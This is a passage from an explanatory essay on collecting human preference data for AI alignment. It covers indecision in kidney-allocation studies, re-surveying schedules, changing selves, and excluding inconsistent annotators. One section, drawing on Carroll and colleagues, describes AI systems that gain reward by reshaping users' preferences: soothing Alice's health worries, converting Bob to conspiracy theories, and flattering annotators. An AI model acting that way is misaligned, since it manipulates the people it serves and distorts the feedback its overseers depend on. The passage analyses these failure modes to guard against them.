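$$P(\text{coin}) = \frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda} + e^{d} + e^{-d}}$$

Here *λ* measures how readily the person declines to choose. If *λ* is 1, they toss a coin 58% of the time when the patients are equal and 27% of the time when *d* is 2. In other versions, people decline when both patients seem deserving, when neither does, or when each patient is better in some respect. McElfresh and colleagues fitted these models to 106 people and found that no single version suited everyone. The version above fitted best for 27% of people, and the standard model for only 5%. Each person's model was fitted to just 20 answers, so some of these results are probably due to chance.

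AI models may not learn indecision well, even from data that include it. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked language models released in 2024 and 2025 to choose which patient should get a kidney or to toss a coin. The models almost never tossed the coin. The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, and the best model's accuracy in predicting people's answers rose from 45% to 66%. But over 60% of the trained models' coin tosses were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models chose a patient in over 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin.

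These mismatches don't necessarily mean the models failed to learn when people hesitate. The researchers trained each model on everyone's answers together, so it had little information about which person was hesitant. If people tossed a coin 30% of the time and a model did so equally often but at random, 70% of its tosses would be mismatches too. A fairer test would check whether the models toss a coin most often on the cases where the largest share of people do.

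Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes from the training data or giving them less weight. A developer who records them as indecision instead can teach the AI to leave those choices to someone else. The main risk is that people use the coin to avoid a hard decision even when they have a view, so the developer should ask them why they chose it, as with low confidence.

If the developer wrongly records Nadia as undecided, the AI doesn't learn that she now prefers B. That does less damage than learning the wrong preference, provided the AI can ask her. If it has to allocate the kidney without asking her, it still needs a rule, and a coin toss is fair only if she would accept one.

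### Asking again after a lasting change

When a change of mind lasts, the new answers are right for now but will eventually go out of date too, so the developer needs a schedule for asking again. Suppose people's views have a variance of 1 and today's estimate has a standard error of 0.30. If views in one month correlate at 0.99 with views in the next, and the drift continues at that rate, the error will pass 0.5 after nearly ten months. If the correlation is 0.95, the error will pass 0.5 in under two months. A pilot study can estimate the correlation. A major event is a reason to ask ahead of schedule.

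To act on the new answers, the developer also has to keep the original answers with their dates, so that it can refit the model, and let people overrule the AI between surveys.

Treating slips as lasting changes in preference makes a model unstable. If someone picks their favorite 80% of the time and the developer replaces each label with a single new answer, 32% of the labels will change in every round even though the person's view hasn't. Collecting several answers per round would prevent most of these changes. Asking again on a schedule also can't correct for the AI's own influence on what people want.

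### Whose preferences count when an AI can change them

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a person's preferences can change and the AI's actions can change them. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it for fast food. The assistant can follow either her earlier request or her current one. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, it could also soothe her worries about her health until she is happy eating badly.

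The researchers compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should score the AI's behavior:

| Who scores the AI | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person as they are at each moment | The AI gains by making them easier to please |
| The person as they are at the end | Earlier objections don't count, so the AI gains even more by changing them |
| The person as they were at the start | The AI holds them to preferences they might have outgrown |
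| The person they would have become without the AI | The AI has no reason to help them improve on that, and may still change them |
| The person at each moment, with the AI forbidden to alter how their preferences develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, with the AI looking only one step ahead | The AI is less capable and may still use tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
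| One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it, and the AI may still change the person |
| Every version of the person, none of whom may do worse than without the AI | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

The researchers' example of Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories, illustrates why the first answer rewards influence. Bob hates the first theory and scores it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one +100. After three theories the total is +100, so an AI that adds up Bob's scores as they come in will convert him. If only Bob's final opinion counts, converting him produces a positive score after just one theory.

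Scoring the AI by the original Bob's preferences prevents this, unless he already believes the theories when the developer records those preferences. In that case, the AI keeps showing him the theories, and if he ever loses interest, it tries to revive it. Retraining on his latest answers may not help, because he will ask for more of the same.

Scoring the AI by the person's original preferences can also reward it for changing the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he hates the life once he is a poet.

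Carroll and colleagues argue that current training methods resemble some of these answers. A recommender system that counts clicks as they happen uses a person's preferences at each moment. A developer who fits a reward model once and then trains on it for a long time uses the person's preferences at the start. Ordinary chatbot training is closer to using their preferences at the end, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, and by then a chatbot can have won them over with flattery. Favoring people's recent answers could have a similar effect if those people already use the AI, so the developer should collect some of the new answers from people who don't use it and compare the two groups.

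These deliberately simple examples show that each scoring rule can fail, but not how often it would. The researchers also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that people would welcome. For example, Bob could be a beginner who hates piano practice and comes to love it. Someone therefore has to judge which changes are acceptable, because that can't be determined mathematically.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

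People face a version of this problem without AI. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices that change what a person values, such as having a child. Someone who doesn't want children may expect to be devoted to a child once it arrives. Their present values count against having one, even though the values they would have as a parent count in favor. Paul also argues that they can't know what being a parent would be worth to them until they become one.

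Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes treating a person as a group made up of their past, present and future selves. The present self decides on behalf of the group, using its own beliefs about what will happen and a weighted average of what all the selves value:

$$U(\text{outcome}) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, U_i(\text{outcome})$$

In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri must choose between working as a conservation officer and joining the police. Conservation work suits her present values. Police work would frustrate her now, but it would probably change her values until it suited her slightly better than conservation work does today. Suppose she scores conservation work at 6, now and later. She scores police work at 3 now, but would score it at 7 after the change. If her present self has weight *α* and her future self has the rest, police work is worth 3*α* + 7(1 − *α*).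 She should join the police only if this is more than 6, which requires *α* to be below 0.25.

Pettigrew bases the weights on how closely two selves are connected through shared memories and beliefs, shared values, and sacrifices that one made for the other. Someone whose younger self gave up years to train as a musician may owe that self some consideration. But Pettigrew acknowledges in a summary, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), that these duties leave a lot of room in setting the weights, so two reasonable people in Aneri's position could choose different careers.

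The proposal answers Paul's question about which values to use, but it requires an estimate of what the future self will value. Pettigrew thinks a person can assign probabilities to those future values, as with any other uncertainty, based partly on what has happened to other people. Paul objects that it is inauthentic to make decisions about your own life from such statistics. This objection is weaker for a developer, who has to estimate other people's preferences anyway.

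Applying the proposal to an AI that can influence people is riskier. Suppose the original Bob scores a life of conspiracy theories at −100 and the converted Bob scores it at +100. If the converted Bob's score gets more than half the weight, converting him counts as worthwhile. Basing the weights on shared values helps, because the converted Bob has little in common with the original and so gets little weight. But if the AI changes Bob gradually and the developer resets the weights around the current Bob after each change, every step may look acceptable.

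Asking Bob afterward whether he approves won't solve this either. Pettigrew discusses a similar worry that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised about nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. If a nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, they may approve of the nudge only because of that change. That is another reason to ask people in advance which changes they would accept.

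### Dropping inconsistent people from the data

Removing inconsistent people is quick, but it can reverse the result, as Ghafouri and colleagues found for some verdicts on harmful content. Suppose 100 people compare two answers. Sixty are consistent, and 33 of them prefer A. The other 40 waver but pick B 65% of the time. B wins 53 to 47 when everyone is counted, but A wins with 55% if the 40 are removed.

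If people's answers keep shifting because they are choosing at random or clicking through to get paid, counting those answers doesn't give them a say, which is a reason to remove them from the training data. But someone who picks option B 65% of the time when asked the same question repeatedly may have a weak preference for B, and removing such people means that only those with strong preferences count. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, the people who wavered most also tended to consider the most facts about each patient. A model trained only on people who answered consistently would learn a simpler view of who deserves a kidney than the whole group holds.

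Some people may also answer inconsistently because the survey confuses them. Suppose half of a sample answers in a second language, and a consistency check rejects 30% of their answers and 10% of everyone else's. The second-language group's share of the data then falls from 50% to about 44%. The developer could restore the balance by giving more weight to the group's remaining answers, but this assumes that those answers represent the rejected ones. Rewriting the confusing questions and asking again avoids that assumption.

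Removing unstable answers is usually better than removing the people who gave them. Someone who wavers between two similar patients may be steady on other cases, and those answers belong in the data. Where they waver, the developer can record a weak preference or indecision, depending on what the repeated answers support. Removing a person entirely makes sense when there is separate evidence that they weren't taking part, such as failed attention checks. The developer should then publish the results with and without those people, and describe who they were, so that anyone affected by the AI can see whose preferences were excluded.
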